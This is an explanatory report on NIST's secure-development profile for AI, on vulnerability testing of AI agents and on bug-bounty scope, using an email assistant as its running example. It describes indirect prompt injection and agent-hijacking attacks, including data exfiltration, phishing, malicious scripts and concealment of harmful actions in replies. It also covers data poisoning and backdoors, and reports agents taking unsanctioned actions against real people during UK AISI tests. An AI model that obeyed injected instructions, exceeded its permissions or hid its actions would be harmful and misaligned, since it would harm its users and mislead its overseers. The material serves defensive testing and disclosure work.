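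- Recommendation (R1): the organisation's policies should support all current security requirements for AI model development, whether they come from laws, contracts or standards.
- Consideration (C1): the organisation should think about reusing or expanding its existing rules for classifying data.
- Note (N1): documentation can take the form of data, model and system cards, which are short descriptions of a dataset, a model or a product.

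A recommendation is something the organisation should do, a consideration is something it should consider doing, and a note only gives information. Each has its own identifier, such as PO.1.2.R1, so a contract can cite a single sentence of the profile. The difference matters to anyone checking a developer's work, because a developer who thinks about a consideration and decides against it has still followed the profile.

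### What the profile adds for AI

These are the six new tasks:

| Task | Priority | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Continuously monitor software running in development environments for suspicious activity |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protect the data used for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning a model |
| PS.1.3 | High | Protect the model's weights and configuration parameters |
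| PW.3.1 | High | Analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Record where the data came from, and which data has no known origin |
| PW.3.3 | Medium | Include adversarial samples in the training and testing data |

PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 exist because code is only part of what determines an AI system's behaviour. Source code determines how the PDF viewer behaves, so protecting the code protects the product. In a language model, a fairly small program does arithmetic on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. An attacker can change what the model does without touching the program, by altering the weights or, at an earlier stage, the training data. Booth and colleagues describe this as a "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data".

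Model weights and training data may also need to be kept secret. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the owner's restrictions and use the copy to develop white-box attacks. Stolen training data may contain personal information. Booth and colleagues don't extend their advice on confidentiality to public data or to models whose weights anyone can download, but their advice on detecting tampering still applies to both.

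NIST's profile recommends keeping a model's weights apart from the training data, giving as few people and programs as possible access to them, and allowing only indirect access. For example, staff can use a model through a service that accepts questions and returns answers, without being able to copy the model. Stronger measures, in proportion to the risk, include encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. The profile also recommends that the developer consider preventing all human access to the weights. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, should be stored separately, presumably because an attacker who altered one could change what the main model learned.

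Under PO.5.3, monitoring should cover every part of the development environment that holds a model or related resources, and should raise an alert when activity passes a risk threshold. The AI system itself can also cause problems in that environment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers agents that, during training or evaluation, take significant actions without being told to.

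Practice PW.3, which includes the last three tasks in the table, deals with data poisoning. The suggested methods for PW.3.1 include anomaly detection, filtering and having a person examine the data. In the later experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which suggests that a developer could do this task carefully and still miss an attack. PW.3.2 may therefore be more useful than its medium priority implies. Booth and colleagues accept that nobody can trace the origin of all training data, but if someone later reports a backdoor, engineers can at least start with the data listed as having an unknown origin.

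The profile also changes what developers should look for when they assess risk. PW.1.1, a high-priority task from the SSDF, is to work out how someone might attack the software. For AI, Booth and colleagues add these examples of threats and vulnerabilities:

- poisoned training data
- malicious code or other unwanted content in inputs and outputs
- prompts that put the system out of service
- supply-chain attacks
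- unauthorised disclosure of information
- theft of model weights
- badly configured data pipelines

The list doesn't mention prompt injection by name. The attack on the email assistant falls under both unwanted content in inputs and disclosure of information, but a team could work through the list without thinking of the attack. The list cites the 2024 edition of the attack taxonomy, so a developer should use the list together with the current edition.

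Two other entries apply more directly to the email assistant. In the same task, Booth and colleagues suggest checking that a model doesn't make significant security decisions without a person's involvement. Sending a company's accounts to an outside address is such a decision. Under PW.5.1, developers should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, and clean up or drop those with problems. For this product, checking outputs is likely to work better than checking inputs, because software can easily detect a message to an unfamiliar address, while an instruction hidden in an email may look like any other text.

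### Responding to vulnerabilities

The RV group has nine tasks, all of which come from the SSDF. Six of them have AI-specific additions.

For incoming reports, the basic task (RV.1.1, high priority) is to gather information about possible vulnerabilities from customers, users and public sources, and to investigate every credible report. Booth and colleagues add that a developer should tell users how to report problems and watch databases of vulnerabilities and incidents, including those that cover machine learning libraries. The developer should also log and analyse all of the model's inputs and outputs. This departs from ordinary software practice, in which the maker of a PDF viewer, for example, normally never sees the files its customers open.

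A note defines "users" here as system producers and acquirers who are using the model. An independent researcher who has bought nothing is neither, so the recommendation to tell users where to report vulnerabilities doesn't clearly cover her. A developer could follow it by putting an address in its customer portal, where she wouldn't find it. If she publishes her report, it still counts as information from a public source, but coordinated disclosure is meant to let her tell the developer first.

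Developers should also look for vulnerabilities themselves (RV.1.2, medium). The advice for AI is to scan and test models frequently, mainly with automation, and to audit them periodically.

Task RV.1.3 (medium) is to have a policy on disclosing and remedying vulnerabilities, with the staff and procedures to support it. For AI, the profile recommends that the policy include vulnerabilities in AI models, and that the developer tell users about the models' inherent limitations and how to report security problems. The entry has no criteria for what counts as a vulnerability in a model. It sets no time limit for replying to reports and doesn't mention safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith.

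The SSDF has more practical help, though none of it is specific to AI. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision, suggests making the disclosure programme easy for researchers to find and setting up a dedicated team to handle reports. It also suggests writing plans for different situations, such as a routine report, a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, or a major incident involving several organisations, and having the team rehearse its response periodically. For this task, the draft refers readers to the whole of ISO/IEC 29147, ISO/IEC 30111 and NIST's SP 800-216.

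Under RV.2.1 (medium), the developer should analyse each vulnerability in enough detail to plan a response. The profile adds only that this may involve deep analysis of a model's inputs and outputs to detect departures from normal behaviour. It gives no advice on attacks that work only some of the time, so an engineer has no guidance on how many attempts to make before rejecting a report.

Remediation (RV.2.2, high) has the most useful additions. Booth and colleagues recommend taking into account that rebuilding a model can take far more time and money than changing a few lines of code. The developer should decide in advance when it would stop using a model and when it would return to an earlier version. It should also consider being ready to stop using the model at any time and carry on the model's work by other means. Returning to an earlier version can help if the problem came from a recent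 change, such as a poisoned batch of fine-tuning data. It won't help much against indirect prompt injection, because the earlier versions have the same weakness. The email assistant's maker would need another plan, such as switching off the sending feature until it has added a check.

The remaining four tasks, all of medium priority, are to find the root cause of each vulnerability, look for patterns over time, search for similar vulnerabilities and change the development process to prevent more of them. The profile adds to only the first of these (RV.3.1), noting that being able to review training data afterwards can help. The developer can do this only if it kept the data, but storing data for future reference is only a consideration under PS.1.2, and archiving each release along with a description of its training (PS.3.1) has low priority. A developer who followed only the high-priority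 recommendations could therefore be unable to explain a backdoor when someone reported it.

Apart from the advice on logging and on rebuilding or withdrawing a model, the RV group is ordinary vulnerability handling extended to AI models. This is somewhat useful to a security team that has never accepted reports about a model's behaviour, because NIST now recommends doing so, but the team will have to write most of the procedure itself.

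### Who does what

Booth and colleagues address model producers, system producers and acquirers, but don't say which of them should do each task. An acquirer can agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for each practice and task, and on how each party will attest that it has kept to the agreement.

For the email assistant, such an agreement might divide the work like this:

| Work | Model producer | System producer | Acquirer |
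|---|---|---|---|
| Data and weights | Checks the training data and protects the weights | Does the same for any fine-tuning of its own | Asks whether its staff's messages will become training data |
| Risk assessment | Considers attacks on the model | Considers what an email could make the assistant do | States which information must never leave the company |
| Testing | Tests each new version of the model | Tests the whole assistant, and repeats the tests when the model changes | Asks for the results |
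| Reports | Investigates reports about the model | Receives reports about the product and passes on those that concern the model | Tells staff how to report odd behaviour |
| Remedies | Retrains the model or restores an earlier version | Restricts sending, checks outputs or changes to another model | Switches off the feature and works without it |

The system producer has the hardest position. Under PW.4.4, it should verify a model's integrity, origin and security before using it, and test it thoroughly for vulnerabilities and malicious content. The company in the example only exchanges text with the larger developer's model, so it can test the model's behaviour but can't inspect the weights or training data. It has to rely on what the model producer is willing to state in writing, and a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get much information.

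Booth and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its developer retrains it or adds new sources of data. The system producer can do this only if it knows about the change, so advance notice of new versions is one of the most useful contract terms it could get.

In its November 2026 report on incident management, NIST said that the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users still need to be clarified.

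### What the profile leaves out

The profile, like the SSDF, doesn't cover the deployment and operation of AI systems. It does cover the system producer's decision to give the assistant a sending feature, because integrating a model into other software is part of development. The acquirer's decision to switch the feature on for the finance department is outside its scope, though that decision may affect how much harm an attack causes more than anything the model producer does.

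The profile is also limited to cybersecurity risk. Booth and colleagues name privacy, intellectual property and bias among the risks that organisations have to manage by other means. Managing these risks can conflict with improving security. For example, logging every input to the email assistant would help the company investigate an attack but would also create a large store of other people's correspondence.

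Booth and colleagues describe the profile as a starting point and "not a checklist to follow". Organisations should choose among the tasks according to risk, cost and feasibility, and can change the suggested priorities. This makes sense for a document meant for both small software companies and developers of the largest models. It also means that a supplier who says it "follows SP 800-218A" reveals little unless it lists the tasks it carries out and explains why it left out the rest.

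Finally, the profile has no worked examples for its AI-specific advice. Booth and colleagues wrote that NIST was considering adding a column of examples in a future version to show how a developer might carry out each task. The profile recommends that developers scan models for backdoors (PW.7.2) but doesn't explain how, and no reliable general method exists for detecting them.

The recommendations draw on earlier NIST publications, public comments and a workshop with specialists in January 2024. They represent informed professional opinion, and many take little enough effort that such opinion is sufficient reason to adopt them. Booth and colleagues do not measure whether developers who adopt the practices end up with fewer vulnerabilities.

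### Later NIST documents

NIST has three projects under way that would fill some of these gaps, but none had produced a final document by early December 2026.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), would cover the deployment and operation of AI systems. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Because that framework is for any organisation that manages cybersecurity risk, it will be relevant to acquirers as well as developers. The profile also covers detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards.

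The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, which comes before NIST's usual first public draft. NIST planned to release the first public draft in 2026. In November 2026, after three online working sessions in April and May, NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The project roadmap (NIST, 2025) includes another public workshop, and possibly a second draft, between the first public draft and the final version.

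The control overlays would add more detail on how to do this. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are safeguards such as access restrictions and audit logs. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for a particular situation. NIST (2025) lists five planned overlays, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The email assistant could fall under the overlay for assistants or the one for single agents. For the developers' overlay, NIST proposed mapping the controls to the practices in SP 800-218A, so that an organisation already using SP 800-53 could see which of its existing safeguards count towards those practices.

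So far NIST has issued a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. NIST (2026) intends to include the outline's content in two reports, IR 8605 and IR 8605A. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, in line with the change from "AI" to "SI". That month the project page showed no draft of the developers' overlay.

The third project is the draft revision of the SSDF itself. NIST released it in December 2025 in response to Executive Order 14306, which President Trump signed that June, and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft adds practices on continuous improvement (PO.6) and on robust and reliable updates (PS.4). NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* project page, last updated in April 2026, still lists version 1.1 as the final version.

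The draft would have developers look for vulnerabilities in the software's default and other common configurations as well as in its code, a small change that could matter for AI products. In the introduction, Booth and colleagues also count "incorrect trust assumptions" among the causes of vulnerabilities. This fits the email assistant, which trusts a stranger's text as much as its user's request.

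### Evidence a reviewer could ask for

Under PO.3.3, developers should set up their tools to produce artifacts, which Booth and colleagues define as pieces of evidence. Their examples for AI are attestations of the origin and integrity of training datasets. Someone judging a developer's work, such as an auditor or a prospective customer, could ask for these records:

- The list of tasks the developer adopted, with reasons for leaving out the others, and the record of which parts of the model its secure development practices don't cover. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping such a record because nobody can fully track how training produces a model's weights.
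- The agreement that divides tasks among the model producer, system producer and acquirer. If nobody has responsibility for passing on reports, a finder's message may go unanswered.
- The risk assessment for the current version (PW.1.1). For a product like the email assistant, it should mention indirect prompt injection even though the profile's list doesn't.
- The register of training data (PW.3.2), including data of unknown origin. A developer that trained on text from the web and has no unknown entries probably hasn't looked carefully.
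- The names of the people and programs with access to the weights, and recent alerts from monitoring, with a note of what staff did about each one (PS.1.3 and PO.5.3).
- Cryptographic hashes or digital signatures for the released model (PS.2.1), so that a customer with a copy can check that nobody has altered it.
- Security test results dated after the most recent retraining (PW.8.2).
- The disclosure policy, with an explicit statement that it covers the behaviour of models (RV.1.3). The reviewer should try to find the reporting address without logging in as a customer.
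- The written criteria for withdrawing a model or restoring an earlier version (RV.2.2), and the result of any rehearsal.

Policies are easy to write, so the reviewer should also ask to see one real vulnerability report about a model and the developer's record of handling it. The record should show when the report arrived, who reproduced the problem and on which version, what the developer decided about the risk, what it changed, and whether it then looked for the same problem elsewhere. If the developer has never received such a report, the reviewer can submit a harmless test report and see who answers.

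## Testing an AI system for vulnerabilities

A security test of an AI system is more like an experiment than a scan for known defects. The tester attacks the system many times and counts how often the attacks work, and the result holds only for the attacks, version and settings used. By contrast, the maker of a PDF viewer can run a scanner that compares the product's code and libraries with a list of known defects. Each defect is either present or absent, and the result changes only when someone changes the code or the list.

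The email assistant needs both kinds of testing. A scanner can find an outdated library in it, but would miss a flaw in how it handles a stranger's email.

### The steps of a test

Suppose the company behind the assistant wants to know how easily a stranger's email can make the assistant send out private messages. The tester first has to decide how much of the system to test. She could test the model alone, the model with the company's system prompt and filters, or the whole product with an inbox and the ability to send email. She needs the whole product because the question is about messages leaving the company. She also writes down the attacker's abilities and limits. In this case, the attacker can send an email but can't see the system prompt or the rest of the mailbox.

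She should use a mailbox of invented messages, and no test message should be able to reach a real person. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes changes it made after a test went wrong in July 2026. The institute had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. According to UK AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened.

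Next, she decides what counts as a successful attack. "A message containing text from the accounts email went to an outside address" is a good criterion, because a program can check it against the log of outgoing mail. "The assistant misbehaved" is too vague, because two people could judge the same run differently. If she also cares whether the user would notice, she needs a second criterion for what the assistant tells the user.

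The tester then chooses the attacks. She can use NIST's taxonomy to pick the relevant classes and take known examples from public collections, but she should also write new attacks for this product. She can develop these on some user requests and test them on others, so that she doesn't count attacks that work only on the requests she tuned them for.

She runs each attack many times and restores the mailbox to the same state before each run. Someone else should be able to repeat the test from her records, which should include:

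- the exact version of the model, or the date and time of each run if the model producer doesn't identify versions
- the system prompt, filters, tools and permissions
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words
- the full text of each attack and of the user request that went with it
- the rule or program that decided whether an attack had succeeded
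- the number of attempts and successes, including runs that ended in a technical error

The report should give counts as well as percentages. If 12 of 200 attempts succeed, the observed attack success rate is 6 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3.5 to 10 per cent. In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their figures. NIST's staff showed on data from 22 language models that a more elaborate statistical model often estimates the uncertainty more precisely. The data came from tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the advice applies equally to attacks, where results also vary from one task to another.

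### Dioptra

Dioptra is free software for running such experiments. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* says users can find out which attacks make a model perform worse, and by how much. For example, they could measure how a classifier's accuracy on road signs falls as the share of poisoned training images rises. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers swap in different datasets, models, attacks and defences. A tester can therefore change one part and keep the others fixed.

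thenote.app's *NIST Releases an Open-Source Platform for AI Safety Testing*, a summary of press coverage, lists three groups of attack: evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which the attacker queries a model to learn about it or its training data. It also mentions a record of where each result came from, which helps others to reproduce it. These attacks mostly suit predictive AI, such as image classifiers and spam filters. None of the groups includes prompt injection, so a team testing the email assistant would have to write its own plug-ins or use a tool made for agents.

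Open-source development of Dioptra began in 2022, and SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reported that it was in pre-release until 26 July 2024. Anyone can download it from GitHub. *Artificial Intelligence*, from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), lists the center's Dioptra project as "Preparing Draft".

### AI 600-1 and its kinds of red team

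AI 600-1 lists 12 risks of generative AI and just over 200 actions that developers can take, one of which is red teaming. It distinguishes red teams by who takes part:

- Members of the public try the system as ordinary users would. They need not have technical skills, and this kind of exercise can work better with a large group.
- Experts know a field such as medicine or cybersecurity, and can recognise a dangerous answer that a layperson would miss.
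- A combined team uses both when experts are scarce. For instance, experts can check or improve prompts that members of the public have written.
- A team of people and AI uses a generative model to help with the attacks, which can cost less than using people alone.

For the email assistant, the company might ask office workers to look for odd behaviour in everyday use and security specialists to write hostile emails. AI 600-1 also advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before basing decisions on them. This is sensible because a red team's findings depend heavily on who was in it.

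According to an unofficial summary titled *NIST AI 600-1*, by early 2026 NIST had not changed the final text of July 2024 or announced an extension to cover agents. NIST's document gives more guidance on what a model might write than on what an assistant might do with access to someone's mailbox.

### AI 800-1: measuring misuse and testing safeguards

AI 800-1 deals with people who deliberately use a powerful model to cause serious harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The attacker is usually the user, so jailbreaks matter more than indirect prompt injection. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as NIST's AI centre was then called, published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2025. The draft distinguishes how much the model could help an attacker from how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

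US AISI suggests that developers test a model's capabilities with cheap automated tests first, then use slower, more precise ones if the results are unclear or suggest a risk. Evaluators should get the best performance they can out of the model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or fine-tuning, because an attacker might do the same. They should also check whether the test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the score.

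Some capabilities are too dangerous to test directly. An evaluator can instead measure whether the model helps someone make a harmless biological agent with similar properties, or test a single difficult step. If the model does badly on a step the attacker can't avoid, it probably won't help much with the whole task. In an "uplift study", people attempt a task with the model's assistance. The draft focuses on marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what people could already do with other tools. NIST discusses measuring uplift again in its draft SP 2400-801.

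A red team tests the safeguards. US AISI recommends giving the team a clear task, a measure of success and an incentive to succeed, and choosing members who are independent of the developer. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. The developer should compare the team's skills, money and time with those of a realistic attacker, and make up for any shortfall by giving the team more access or an easier task. Without that comparison, a failed attack is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold, because thousands of users trying for a year may get past a filter that stopped three contractors for a week.

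The developer should then record the team's goal, expertise, resources, level of access and time, and summarize the results. All this advice applies equally well to testing the email assistant, though the assistant is outside the draft's main subject.

US AISI describes safeguards as "often underdeveloped and brittle" and says there are few techniques for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions.

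NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the changes between the two drafts of AI 800-1. After comments from more than 70 experts, US AISI added three appendices, covering measurement methods, cyber misuse, and chemical and biological misuse. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk and adapted the advice for models whose weights anyone can download. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. The centre's list of news from NIST, which runs to late November 2026, includes no final version, so anyone citing AI 800-1 in a contract should specify the January 2025 draft.

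Newer guidance has not replaced it. AI 800-2 covers automated tests with fixed sets of questions. NIST opened it for comment until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing from its scope. A January notice in the Federal Register (2026) asked the public for information on securing AI agents, including ways to assess them.

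### The agent-hijacking evaluation of January 2025

NIST has also run its own tests of "agent hijacking", its name for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST first published on 17 January 2025, reports experiments on an agent powered by the upgraded October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, that model was among the most resistant to such attacks.

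The staff used AgentDojo, a free test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It has four simulated settings (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking), each with tools the agent can use. In every scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and while doing it the agent reads material in which an attacker has planted a different task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

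CAISI spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding more serious attack scenarios. In these, the attacker tries to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out large amounts of the user's data, or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is due to meet. The agent frequently complied in all three scenarios.

The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and red teamers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the Workspace tasks, and tested them on Workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though the teams had not designed them for those settings.

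Both measurements used the same model. The 11 per cent figure measured its resistance to attacks that its developer could have known about, and a company that tested only with those would have badly underestimated the risk. The main weakness of fixed attack lists is that developers can train against a published list, while attackers can write new attacks. The experiment covered only one model in simulated settings, so the size of the increase may not be typical, but the reason for it applies to any product.

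CAISI also looked at five of the attacker's tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to copying the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. Running a malicious script, which could open the way to many further attacks, had a high success rate. Stealing large amounts of data had a low rate, but CAISI warned against ignoring it because it would do much more damage than a harmless email. An average gives both the same weight, so a tester should report a separate rate for each kind of harm. Otherwise, a product could get a good overall score by resisting only the trivial attacks.

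### Repeated attempts

Most test frameworks try each attack once, but an attacker can send the same email again at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 6 per cent of the time has about a 71 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, because the probability that all 20 fail is 0.94²⁰, or about 0.29.

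| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 20 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 6% | 71% | 99.8% |

A short test can easily miss a vulnerability. A tester who tries the 6 per cent attack 20 times has a 29 per cent chance of seeing no successes, and might then report the product as safe. As a rule of thumb, if none of n independent attempts succeeds, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, it takes about 50 failed attempts with no successes to rule out rates above 6 per cent, and about 300 to rule out rates above 1 per cent.

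The formula can be badly wrong when the attempts aren't independent or when p is an average over different cases. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every task had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the rate would have reached practically 100 per cent, because the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion. It reached only 80 per cent because the tasks differed, and some kept failing despite the repeated attempts.

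An attack with an average success rate of 6 per cent might work 12 per cent of the time on half of all mailboxes and never on the rest. After 20 tries at one mailbox, the chance of success would be 92 per cent in the vulnerable half and zero in the other. That averages 46 per cent, whereas applying the formula to the 6 per cent average gives 71 per cent. The tester should therefore apply the formula to each case separately and then average the results. An attacker who sends one email to each of 20 randomly chosen mailboxes still has a 71 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

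The assumption that attempts are independent can fail in other ways. With the temperature at zero, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same input, so 20 identical attempts reveal little more than one. An attacker who rewords the email after each failure may do better than the formula predicts, but will do worse if the company blocks their address after the third strange message.

### Later results on agents

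CAISI used hijacking tests again in its 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the DeepSeek models were more vulnerable than leading US models. Evaluators found cases in which attackers could more easily trick them into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

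The security company Gray Swan then ran a much larger exercise, a public competition sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. CAISI helped with the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with 8,648 successes. Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models weren't reliably more secure.

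The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one, which closely resembles the email assistant, a user asks for urgent messages, and a planted email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply hid what had happened. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

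The 0.5 per cent is not directly comparable with the 81 per cent of January 2025, so the two figures do not show that agents had become 160 times safer. The 81 per cent was the success rate of the single best attack, while the competition's rates count every attempt, including beginners' first ideas. Even within the competition, the success rate depends on the denominator. Participants could see an attack's result before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up about 3 per cent of all attempts but nearly 13 per cent of the 67,634 submissions.

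Conditions in the competition also differed from real use. Unlike a stranger sending an email, participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They had only one turn per attack, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's response. Ten of the 13 models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

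The most useful finding for testers is that some attacks transfer between models. Some families of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A team with a small budget should therefore collect attacks that have worked on the most resistant models. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

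### Testing the product with its tools

Testing the email assistant's model in a chat window can show whether it would agree to forward a message. But the chat window can't send messages, and the test can't show what the rest of the product would do. The product might be more dangerous than the test suggests, because its software carries out whatever command the model writes. It might also be safer, if a separate check blocks messages to unfamiliar addresses. A system producer therefore can't simply repeat the model producer's success rate in its own documents.

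US AISI suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards and as part of a product. Comparing the results shows which layer stops an attack. If 40 per cent of hostile emails succeed against the model but the address check stops all the resulting messages, the company knows that its security depends on the check and that it should not remove the check to save time.

*OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a secondary account, reports that when CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, it combined ordinary cybersecurity testing with attacks on the model, and that the wider programme included end-to-end tests of product configurations. An attacker can combine a software bug with a hijacked model, so two teams that test these separately may both miss the danger.

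### When results expire

A scan of version 4.2 of the PDF viewer stays accurate for that version, but a test of the email assistant is accurate only until the model producer updates the model. An update may make old attacks less effective and new ones possible. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, but CAISI's new attacks usually succeeded.

The company should repeat the test after each known update to the model and whenever the system prompt, filters, tools or permissions change. To catch unannounced updates, it could also run a fixed set of attacks on a schedule and watch for changes in how many succeed. It needs enough attempts to tell a real change from chance. With 200 attempts per test, for example, successes could easily rise from 12 to 20 even if the system had not changed.

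A test result can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change, because attackers learn. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to particular defences easily bypassed some that had a reported attack success rate of zero. For this reason, Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition with new scenarios and current models. A test report should therefore give the date of the attacks and the product version.

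### Automated and human testers

Automation makes large numbers of attempts practical. A program can run the same 300 attacks on every new version, restore the mailbox each time and apply the same rule for success. People would be slow at this and make mistakes. Programs can also generate attacks, and developers of leading models already use AI systems trained to do so.

Automatic grading has its own errors, especially when a language model judges another model's answers. In the competition, the judge scored each reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion and passed it if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on their data. A tester who relies on such a judge should read a sample of its decisions, including attacks that it marked as failures.

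Human testers are useful because they find vulnerabilities that nobody has listed. A red-teaming exercise raised the measured rate from 11 to 81 per cent. However, testers vary greatly in skill. A few participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results, so hiring better testers may help more than hiring more of them. Human testing is also hard to repeat, because the same people will know more the next time.

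For the email assistant, a reasonable plan would be to have specialists attack the whole product before launch and after any major change, then add every successful attack to a set of automated tests for routine use. The company should hide some of these attacks from the engineers who build the defences. Otherwise the engineers may tune the product to block those exact emails, and the attack success rate will fall without the assistant becoming much harder to attack.

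## Testing someone else's system and reporting what you find

A researcher who tests another company's AI system needs permission first, because a researcher's hundreds of hostile emails to an assistant look the same as a thief's. Even a company that sells an email assistant built on another company's model may need the model producer's consent to test it, since producers' usage policies often forbid attempts to draw out harmful output.

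A researcher usually gets permission through a company's published disclosure policy or its bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports. Either should list the products outsiders may test and the kinds of finding the company accepts. If the company has neither, she can write to ask for permission, naming the product, the dates, the accounts she will use and the attacks she plans, but she shouldn't treat silence as consent.

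Anthropic's bug bounty policy, published on 7 May 2026, shows what such permission can involve. Researchers register their test accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme, and add their HackerOne name to each request. They may not attack anyone else's account, keep data they come across, or exploit a vulnerability further than they need to prove it exists. If they see someone's data by accident, they must mention it in the report.

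A finder could test the email assistant under similar rules by opening two accounts of her own, one to send the hostile email and one to receive it. Attacking a real customer's inbox might look more convincing, but it would mean reading a stranger's mail.

### What four companies accept

OpenAI has a security bounty and, since March 2026, a separate safety bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. Microsoft has a bounty for its Copilot assistants, and ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reported that the company was extending its bounties to all its products and to third-party code.

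| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted if a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and causes a harmful action or a leak, at least 50 per cent of the time | Out of scope, except in private programmes on particular harms |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned by name; the bounty covers infrastructure and code | Out of scope; reports go to an email address or a specialised programme |
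| Google | Accepted if it causes a harmful action or leaks data | Out of scope; users report them through the product's feedback button |
| Microsoft | Usually earns nothing unless it affects the security of someone other than the attacker | Mostly ruled out by the same condition, since the user is the attacker |

Press reports on Google's rules seem to contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections were out of scope. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists one as an example of a qualifying bug: an injection that summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. This is almost the same as the attack on the email assistant. The survey of reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likely explains the difference. It found that Google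 defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them and sends content violations elsewhere.

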